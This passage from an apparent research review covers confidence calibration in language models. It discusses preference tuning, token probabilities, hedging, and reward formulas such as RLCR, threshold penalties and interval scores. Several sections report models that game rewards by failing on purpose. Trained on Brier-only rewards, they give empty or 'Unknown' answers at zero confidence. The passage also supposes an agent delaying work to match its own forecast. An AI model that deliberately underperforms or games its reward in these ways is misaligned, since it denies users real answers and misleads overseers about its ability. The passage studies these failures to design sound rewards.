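The copies of the worse answer differed only in a random number, so the reward models were giving higher scores for high stated confidence itself. This bias is harder to trace to raters. As Leng and colleagues point out, preference data generally contains no stated confidence scores, so raters had little chance to reward them. The reward models may have learned to penalize hedging words and generalized from that, or they may reward high marks of any kind.

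### Stated confidence

Leng and colleagues then tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The table shows how Llama did on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without reasoning first. The average confidence is the accuracy plus the calibration error, which assumes all of the error is overconfidence.

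| Training | Right | Calibration error | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 72% | 0.21 | 93% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76% | 0.17 | 94% | 0.58 |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 77% | 0.22 | almost 100% | 0.51 |
| PPO-M (corrected reward model) | 77% | 0.12 | 89% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C (corrected reward calculation) | 77% | 0.05 | 82% | 0.58 |

Leng and colleagues say ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but for Llama's direct answers it did so on only two of their six tests. On the other four, calibration error fell because accuracy rose more than confidence. The calculated increase in average confidence was less than two percentage points on every test for both models, so most of the overconfidence was there before preference tuning started.

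The reward model's bias had a much larger effect when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. Llama's scores were then close to the maximum for every answer and no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that training can amplify a reward model's bias, though the effect on Mistral was smaller.

PPO-M and PPO-C are two remedies that Leng and colleagues propose. PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of answers with random confidence scores, teaching it to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. PPO-C keeps the old reward model but has it score each answer with the confidence statement removed. It then adjusts the score by comparing it with a running average of recent scores:

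adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Stated confidence runs from 0 to 1 here. If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 2 earns a reward of 3 with full confidence and 1 with zero confidence. An answer that scores 0 earns −1 with full confidence and 1 with zero confidence.

Both remedies lowered the calibration error with little loss in the general quality of the answers. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the Llama model scored 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C, compared with 8.00 after ordinary PPO. However, calibration remained poor when the model was usually wrong. On school mathematics problems that it had to answer without writing out its steps, Llama got only about one in ten right, and its calibration error stayed at 0.80 or more.

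Confidence scores still distinguished poorly between correct and incorrect answers. For direct answers, the AUROC after either remedy was between 0.49 and 0.61 on every test, so the training had mostly lowered the scores without making them more informative.

PPO-C's formula also has a flaw because its reward changes linearly with stated confidence. The model's expected reward is highest at full confidence when the answer's expected score is above the running average, and at zero confidence when it is below, so the model never gains by stating a figure in between. Stating zero confidence also lets the model avoid a penalty for a poor answer, because the reward then equals the running average regardless of the answer's quality.

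### Token probabilities

The evidence that tuning harms calibration is strongest for token probabilities. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when these were suitably formatted. A preference-tuned model looked miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 before tuning to 0.074 after.

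The temperature correction applies the same adjustment to every answer, so if it works, tuning has exaggerated the differences between the model's probabilities but has not erased the information in them.

Hu and colleagues found no major model release since GPT-4 that explicitly evaluated calibration, so the newer comparisons mostly cover models with public weights. The broadest is in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), who sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

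Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of base models to pretraining. Suppose a model is 70% confident in a group of answers that are right only 60% of the time. It could predict its training text better by moving some probability to other answers, so pretraining tends to close the gap. This requires the model to estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. That is hard when it has to reason first, and base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident.

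Training for reward can make a model overconfident. If there is a 60% chance that a bridge opened in 1857 and a 40% chance that it opened in 1859, and raters reward the right answer, a model that always says "1857" will be rewarded 60% of the time, more than if it sometimes said "1859". Training therefore pushes the model's measured confidence in "1857" from 60% towards 100%, although the model has learned nothing about the bridge. Developers usually limit this effect by penalizing a model for drifting too far from its starting point.

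Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a similar argument about reinforcement learning and extend it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO rewards a growing gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, whether or not the probabilities match how often each is right. Token probabilities can therefore become overconfident even without the rater preference for confidence that the usual explanation starts from.

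The most dramatic figures come from *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared base and tuned versions of five models on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an error as confident if the average probability of the answer's tokens was at least 95%.

| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
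| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | 0.38 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.04 | 0.40 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.26 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.02 | 0.26 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.07 | 0.37 | 104 | 2,061 |

Preference tuning is not responsible for all of this. The tuned models had also trained on demonstrations and sometimes on checkable answers. When Huang and colleagues followed models through successive stages of training, they found that training on demonstrations had already concentrated the models' probabilities on fewer options. Preference tuning then widened the top option's lead over the second, even when the top option was wrong.

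The tuned models were also less accurate. Mistral Nemo's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 47.6%, which would have added about 0.10 to its calibration error even if its confidence had not changed.

The chat format accounts for much of the rest. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three tuned models bare text to complete, without the markers that normally surround a conversation. Under this condition, 51% of the increase in confident errors remained for Mistral 7B, 34% for Qwen3 8B and only 15% for Llama 3 8B. These counts don't support their conclusion that changes to the models themselves explain most of the increase. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related finding that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

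Whether tuning also harms discrimination is less clear. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of a method based on repeated sampling fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones. Xie and colleagues instead used token probabilities, including the probability that a model answered "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct, and found average AUROC values between 0.75 and 0.81 on five tuned models. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) suggests that the result also depends on when confidence is measured. After reinforcement learning, a Qwen model's confidence was uninformative early in its reasoning but separated right answers from wrong ones well once the model had committed to an approach.

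More training on demonstrations can repair some of the damage. Xie and colleagues trained the already tuned Qwen3 4B on correct answers, many of them its own. Its calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88, whereas further reinforcement learning or DPO made its confidence less reliable. But in *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), calibration was worse after the last pass through a set of demonstrations than after the first in 110 of 216 combinations of model, data and confidence measure.

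Huang and colleagues propose limiting how far DPO can widen the gap between two answers, with a lower limit when the starting model is less certain. Compared with ordinary DPO, this reduced confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the training data but by only 2% after one, so it mainly prevents the harm from overtraining.

### Hedging words

Preference tuning seems to shift a model's wording from doubt toward certainty. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2, mostly with prompts that asked the models to express their certainty or explain their reasoning. Hedges outnumbered phrases of certainty in the base versions and in the GPT-3 version trained only on demonstrations, but the reverse was true in the preference-tuned versions.

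This evidence is weaker than that on token probabilities. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the tuned versions of Llama 2 had also trained on demonstrations. The pattern also wasn't universal. Of the nine deployed chatbots Zhou and colleagues tested, six used significantly more phrases of certainty than hedges, but two of the smaller ones used more hedges.

Hedges may have been rare before preference tuning, so it is also doubtful that they "disappear". When the prompt asked only for an answer, about 6% of the chatbots' replies contained any expression of doubt or certainty. Yona and colleagues argue that base models seldom express doubt unprompted either, because they learned from text written in an authoritative tone. If so, preference tuning's main fault is that it fails to teach hedging, and developers would have to teach it rather than preserve it.

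### Does the same tuning cause needless hedging?

OpenAI's update to GPT-5.3 Instant implied that one model can be both overconfident and evasive. If raters simply disliked doubt, that couldn't explain why an assistant would answer a settled question with "This is a complex question". But raters may dislike doubt about facts and reward caution on sensitive topics. If so, the same training could push a model towards overconfidence on factual questions and evasion on sensitive ones.

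The best evidence that tuning can favour evasion comes from a study of vague answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write specific and vague versions of answers to 100 questions, most of them about research on language technology. In their example, the vague answer is that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", and the specific answer is that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models. Both the reward models and AI systems acting as judges favoured the vague versions more often than people did, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

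Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are harder to prove false, so raters may have penalized them less in the training data. A vague answer doesn't need hedging words; the one about exercise contains no "may" or "perhaps". A reward model could therefore penalize hedging words and still reward vagueness, and an assistant trained on it could learn to give vague answers in a confident tone.

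The researchers partly corrected the bias by training the reward models on extra pairs in which they had deliberately made the rejected answer vague. The models' disagreement with people about vagueness then fell by about 23 percentage points, and the models' scores on a general test hardly changed.

There is less evidence on sensitive topics. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that refusing to answer had little influence on which replies raters preferred in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Hu and colleagues describe models that refuse harmless requests because of a word such as "kill", but they cite studies in which users found flat refusals frustrating and preferred partial help. This caution may therefore come more from safety training or developers' instructions than from what ordinary raters prefer.

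Tuned models can hedge too much when told to be careful. When Huang and colleagues instructed a tuned Llama 3 8B to express uncertainty, its confident errors fell by only 5.6%, and it kept just 65% of its correct answers. This shows how badly the model followed a request for caution, but it doesn't show that preference tuning caused the problem.

None of these studies compares raters' reactions to hedging on sensitive and ordinary questions, so the explanation is still a guess. Researchers could test it by showing raters pairs of answers that are identical except that one includes a hedge. Some pairs would cover settled but sensitive facts, such as the safety of childhood vaccines, and others would cover equally settled facts that nobody argues about. If raters preferred the hedge only on the sensitive facts, researchers could train one model on those choices and another on the same data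 with the hedged pairs removed. If only the first model added needless caveats, that would show that the raters' preferences had caused them.

### Do users want decisive answers?

A developer might defend confident assistants by saying that users want them. Yona and colleagues describe the objection that constant hedging slows people down and can look like incompetence, particularly in fast work such as coding. Hu and colleagues add that in some products only the accuracy of the single best answer matters. They also cite user studies in which people often preferred direct, confident replies.

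They reply that a model can have a reliable estimate of its confidence without displaying it. A company could use the estimate to decide when to search for more information or pass a question to a person, and still show the user one clear answer. Yona and colleagues reply that an assistant can express doubt about only one date or one line of code and state the rest of the answer directly. They also exclude creative work, where invention is welcome.

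The answers people prefer when reading may also differ from the ones that help them later. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game about obscure capital cities. Players saw an AI assistant's answer and chose to rely on it or look the answer up later. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for choosing to look it up.

In a preliminary round without feedback, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. Readers therefore take an answer without a hedge as a confident one.

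In the first 20 questions of the game, one group saw Marvin give five wrong answers with certainty, while another saw him hedge five right answers. His wording was reliable for the remaining 30 questions.

| Marvin's early fault | Good decisions in the faulty rounds | Good decisions in the reliable rounds |
|---|---|---|
| False certainty | 76% | 86% |
| Needless doubt | 66% | 98% |

Needless doubt did more harm at first, which supports the complaint that hedging gets in the way. But the players who saw it recovered almost completely, while those who saw false certainty were still making worse decisions 30 questions later. Each group had only 25 people before the researchers removed the lowest scorers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

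An answer can often be both decisive and honest, as "10 to 16 weeks, about 90% sure" is, but the product argument also treats the two as opposites. The homeowner might be happier with "12 weeks" on the day she asks, and a developer who measured satisfaction only on that day would rate that answer higher, even if she still had no kitchen in week 15.

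## Which rewards make honest confidence the best policy

Raters usually judge an answer before anyone knows whether it was right, so their preferences are a poor guide to honest confidence. If a question has a known answer, a developer can instead base the reward on a formula that compares the model's reply with that answer. But the most common formula makes bluffing the model's best policy, and an obvious replacement makes it best to fail on purpose.

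### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

The common scoring formula gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this formula. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, and abstaining scores 0, so any guess with some chance of being right does better. Even a random birthday, right about one time in 365, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

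Models will always have gaps to fill with such guesses. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in those cases. But developers choose between models partly by benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined use right-or-wrong scoring.

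*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives an example from the factual test SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets over three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

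The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence above which the model should answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, which is the rule AA-Omniscience uses, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

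Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized errors like this and told candidates so. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in the question too. A model that abstains when unsure will outscore one that guesses if each error loses 9 points, but will score lower if errors carry no penalty. No imperfect model can therefore be best under every penalty unless the question states which one applies.

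Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, adding a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the precaution removed errors but also some right answers, so a developer who adopted it would fall in the rankings. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved every model's score. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

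### Announcing the score without training

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how announcing a scoring rule affects a model that hasn't been trained on it. Their prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If *p* is the model's confidence that its answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when 2*p* − 1 is more than 0.4, which means *p* is above 70%. The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence as a number and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers then made it guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

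On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of the wrong answers it had normally given but only 19% of the right ones, so its abstentions were far from random. Ranking the answers by stated confidence and dropping the lowest worked slightly better for this model, but not for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Llama 3 8B. Without the request for a confidence figure, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions and chose them less well.

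Zong and colleagues also announced some extreme payoffs. They appear to have left the five principles out of these runs, which would explain why the first row differs from the figures above.

| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Answering pays above | Errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
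| 1 / −1 / 40 | never | 78% | 68% |

GPT-5 mini clearly wasn't calculating expected payoffs. A hundredfold increase in the penalty for errors changed almost nothing. When abstaining earned 40 points, no answer was worth giving, but the model still gave two thirds of its correct answers. Telling a model how it will be scored can make it more careful, but doesn't set a precise threshold for answering. A developer probably has to train the model on the score to do that.

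### Rewarding stated confidence

A model trained on a single threshold of 75% answers "I don't know" whether its confidence is 5% or 70%, and at 70% the user loses an answer that was probably right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop attempting hard questions, and then it can't learn to solve them. The alternative is to have the model always answer and state a confidence *c*, with a reward that depends on both.

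The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so for any given answer, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence. The reward would be −(*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But the model also chooses the answer. If it honestly states a confidence of *p*, its expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), or −0.24 when it is 60% sure. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence, its reward is 0, the highest possible. A reward is gameable when a model can raise it by answering worse on purpose.

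Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier reward alone, and it soon gave only empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. The model was perfectly calibrated because none of its answers were correct.

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for being right:

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

The expected reward for reporting confidence honestly is now *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model gains by finding the answer most likely to be right and then truthfully stating the probability that it is right.

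The extra point for a right answer has to be large enough to outweigh the expected Brier penalty. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 for a model that is 30% sure. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence still earns 0, so the model does better by giving one. The table compares the rewards at three levels of belief. The log score, another proper scoring rule, gives a penalty of −ln *c* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one.

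| Reward | Honest, 30% sure | Honest, 60% sure | Honest, 90% sure | Wrong on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Correctness + log score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0 |

### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. In a second experiment, they used 15,000 mathematics problems. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence. For comparison, they trained the same base model for correctness alone.

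| Test | Reward | Right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
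| Five other sets, after mathematics training | Correctness | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Five other sets, after mathematics training | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on the tasks it trained for. The rise in AUROC is the most encouraging result, because the model's confidence now differed between right and wrong answers. Leng and colleagues' remedies for preference tuning had mostly just lowered the confidence scores. Still, an AUROC of 0.69 is modest, and a calibration error above 0.2 on unfamiliar questions is large.

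The model trained for correctness put its confidence between 85% and 100% on almost every question. On one test, CommonsenseQA, about 90% of its answers happened to be right, so it looked well calibrated there.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the correctness-trained model had to write the same kind of analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without any analysis, using fewer than half as many tokens.

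A second model trained to judge the first one's answers did better than RLCR on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but the user has to run two models. RLCR also reached 0.78 when the researchers first showed the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis. That version's accuracy on other subjects fell to 44%, partly because it would reach the right answer in its reasoning and then write an unrelated number in the answer slot. Adding one line to the prompt brought accuracy back up to 50%.

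Keeping the Brier reward away from the answer can also stop gaming. Damani and colleagues took the correctness-trained model and applied the reward only to the tokens of its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62% and the calibration error was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53.

### A general test for gameable rewards

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe in general. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. They require that

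- *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls;
- stating *c* = *p* gives the best expected reward;
- the honest expected reward, *p* × *f*(*p*) + (1 − *p*) × *g*(*p*), rises with *p*.

For honesty to be best, a model must gain nothing by stating a confidence higher or lower than its true belief. If *f*(*c*) is the reward for a right answer given with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one, this requires *c* × *f*′(*c*) + (1 − *c*) × *g*′(*c*) = 0 at every *c*. An honest model's expected reward, as a function of its true belief *p*, then has slope *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*). Since *f* rises and *g* falls, this gap is smallest at the lowest confidence, so it only needs checking there. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when both are given with almost no confidence, the reward can't be gamed.

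With a Brier term of weight *k*, a right answer earns 1 − *k* + 2*kc* more than a wrong answer given at the same confidence *c*. This gap is smallest at zero confidence, where it equals 1 − *k*, so a right answer never earns less than a wrong one as long as the weight is at most 1. RLCR uses a weight of 1. With the log score, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness can make up for it.

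(Plain right-or-wrong scoring passes a weaker version of this test. It gives a model no reason to answer badly, but also no reason to state its confidence truthfully.)

Tan and colleagues also prove that these rewards are closely related to the threshold penalties of Kalai and colleagues. For example, three tests might have thresholds of 0, 50% and 75%, and deduct 0, 1 and 3 points for an error. The model gives one answer and states its confidence once, and a program enters the answer in every test whose threshold is below that confidence. If the model is 60% sure and says so, the program enters its answer in the first two tests but not the third.

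| Stated confidence | Tests entered | Total if right | Total if wrong | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0, 50% | 2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0, 50%, 75% | 3 | −4 | 0.2 |

If a model understates its confidence, it can miss thresholds where its expected reward is positive, and if it overstates its confidence, it can clear thresholds where its expected reward is negative. With a continuous range of thresholds, even a small misstatement lowers the expected reward. Every reward that passes the weaker test is a weighted collection of such thresholds, plus fixed amounts that are either higher for right answers or the same for right and wrong ones. RLCR corresponds to giving threshold *t* a weight of 2(1 − *t*), so low thresholds count most. Integrating the weighted rewards from 0 to *c* gives the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*²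 for a wrong one.

The weights determine how much expected reward each mistake loses. Under RLCR, a model whose true confidence is 80% loses 0.0225 whether its stated confidence is 95% or 65%. Under the reward that weights all thresholds equally, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, it loses 0.127 for stating 95% but only 0.038 for stating 65%. Stating its true confidence still earns the highest expected reward, but a model that can't do this exactly does better to err on the low side. The researchers arranged eight rewards on a spectrum from those that are lenient towards overconfidence to those that are lenient towards underconfidence, and the trained models' biases mostly followed that order. A developer could use this to choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more heavily for a medical assistant than for a quiz game.

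### Do models really game these rewards?

A model can earn more of a gameable reward by failing on purpose, but it may never learn to do so in training. Tan and colleagues tested this on three small open models. The table shows accuracy for one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B. "HotpotQA with gaps" is the version with paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA with gaps, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, hard | HotpotQA, complete |
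|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 32% | 42% | 63% | 21% | 66% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% | 65% |
| Correctness + log score | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| RLCR | 31% | 40% | 63% | 20% | 65% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 32% | 29% | 61% | 19% | 64% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model stopped solving DeepMath problems altogether. On HotpotQA with gaps, it lost about a sixth of its right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones, as one would expect if it were choosing which questions to give up on. Some of its replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With a different reward, the same model got 42% of the hard DeepMath problems right, so the training reward had produced evasion that a user would mistake for modesty.

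The theory doesn't predict where this happens. Doubling the Brier term makes failing on purpose earn more reward than trying whenever the model is less than 50% sure. That should include most of the hard Big-Math problems, yet accuracy there stayed the same. Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the log score. In a guessing game built to keep the model unsure, it soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, but on HotpotQA it kept trying and got 59.5% right. The HotpotQA test questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, so giving up would have been least attractive there. A developer who sees no gaming on one set of questions can't assume that the reward is safe on harder ones.

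The size of the penalty matters as well as its form. When Tan and colleagues scaled the log term down to about a fifth, the model benefited from failing only if it was less than about 1.3% sure, and they saw no gaming.

Passing the theoretical test does not guarantee good training either. The Brier-log hybrid passes it, but the model trained on it got only 29% of the hard DeepMath problems right. This may be because the hybrid gives very little reward for doubtful attempts. When a model is 30% sure of its answer, the expected reward is 0.05 points, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under plain correctness.

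### Training for several answers at once

An RLCR model gives one answer with one confidence. When Damani and colleagues sampled it repeatedly on unfamiliar questions, the confidences it gave to conflicting answers often added up to more than 100%. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to list several answers in one reply, each with a probability. Ellinger and Groh's scoring could not credit replies that gave several answers, such as "New York or Los Angeles".

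The reward is the number of right answers in the list minus the Brier term, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. In a list of *K* answers, averaging gives each squared gap a weight of 1/*K*, which is never above the safe limit of 1. When confidence is reported honestly, an answer with probability *p* of being right adds *p* − *p*(1 − *p*)/*K* to the expected reward.

On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can be plausible, the trained model listed on average 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three. Three separate replies from a single-answer RLCR model contained on average 0.65 distinct correct diagnoses and took nearly three times as many tokens. But the trained model's first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so someone who will read only one answer is better off with the single-answer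 model here. On programming tasks, however, the accuracy of the first answer improved from 27% to 48%.

The probabilities were good on DDXPlus and poor on HotpotQA with gaps, where the calibration error of the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its confidences add up to 100%, although the rules allowed a lower total. In one medical example, it gave 40% to tuberculosis, 30% to pneumonia and 30% to bronchitis, leaving nothing for any other disease. On HotpotQA with gaps, the list contained the right answer only about 27% of the time, so the total should usually have been far lower. To report its confidence honestly, the model has to reserve some probability for "none of these", which the training did not teach it to do.

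### Ranges

For questions like the homeowner's, a developer could use the negative of the interval score as the reward. Failing on purpose doesn't raise this reward in the same way, because the model can't choose the true value and the score penalizes a range that misses it. The main weakness is that the score can't be calculated for a reply that gives no range.

Suppose "10 to 16 weeks" is the assistant's honest 90% range, and the job falls outside it one time in ten, by two weeks on average. The expected interval score is 6 + 20 × 0.1 × 2 = 10, so the expected reward is −10. If replies without a range earn 0, "it varies" beats every honest range, just as a blank answer beats an honest attempt under the Brier score alone. The developer therefore has to penalize replies without a range. If the penalty is 40, the model should give a range whenever it expects an interval score below 40, and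 the penalty works like the threshold of Kalai and colleagues.

Training should also vary the confidence level in the prompt, because training at a single level could teach the model to give intervals of one habitual width. This might explain the flat coverage in FermiEval. If the model can influence the outcome, it can also game the score in a way that resembles failing on purpose. For example, an AI agent that predicts how long its own task will take could score well by delaying its finish until the predicted time.

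### The need for an answer key

All these rewards depend on knowing whether the answer was right, so mistakes in checking affect what the model learns about confidence. If a program wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, a model that is always right will learn to say "90% sure". A judge that accepts some bluffs will teach overconfidence. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because errors in checking other kinds of answer could make training unstable.

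The checker must also require the right level of detail. Asked who wrote *The Golden Gate*, a model can answer "a novelist" with complete confidence. If the checker accepts that answer, RLCR gives it the full reward of 1, while an honest "Alistair MacLean, 70% sure" earns 0.49 on average. RLCR prevents evasion through low confidence but not through vague answers. To prevent both, the developer has to require a fixed level of detail, as HotpotQA does by comparing the answer with an exact string, or reward detailed answers more, as Ellinger and Groh did.

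Some questions have no agreed right answer, even in principle. If the paragraph needed to answer a question is missing, a model could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or make a guess with nearly 0%. Tan and colleagues leave open which of these a developer should reward. There is also no answer key for whether oak doors are worth five more weeks without a kitchen, so these reward formulas can't teach an assistant how to discuss that. The length of the renovation does have a right answer, but nobody knows it until the work is finished, so a developer would need records of finished jobs to train on.

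Even with a perfect answer key, a reward based on the stated confidence number does not depend on the words around it. An assistant could put "80% sure" in the middle of a paragraph of disclaimers without lowering its reward.

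## Training models to choose their hedges

Even if a model is rewarded for giving a well-calibrated number, the rest of its answer can still mislead readers. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, found that language models often add invented backstories to trivia answers, such as "I remember seeing this movie on the big screen". Details like this make an answer sound better founded than it is, and a reader may give them more weight than a percentage at the end. One number also isn't enough for a long answer. If a biography makes 30 claims and ends with "80% sure", the reader can expect about six errors but doesn't know where to look for them. Researchers have therefore tried training models on the wording itself, or rewriting it after the model has answered.

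### Training a model on hedged copies of its own answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, took answers that a model had already given, added suitable hedges, and trained the model on the result. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has five steps:

1. Ask the model a question ten times.
2. For each answer, measure how many of the other nine do not contradict it.
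3. Look up the hedge for that share. For example, 40% to 55% gives "possible", 80% to 90% gives "very likely", and anything above 90% gives "certain".
4. Add the hedge to the answer. Either a second model weaves it into the sentence, or a program appends a phrase such as "It is very likely."
5. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers.

The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the hedge depends only on how consistent the model's own answers are. Eikema and colleagues applied it to three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,654 questions from PopQA. The table shows the faithfulness score and accuracy of the largest model, OLMo 2 13B, on PopQA and on two question sets left out of its hedging training, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA.

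| Version | Faithfulness: PopQA / NQ / TriviaQA | Right: PopQA / NQ / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
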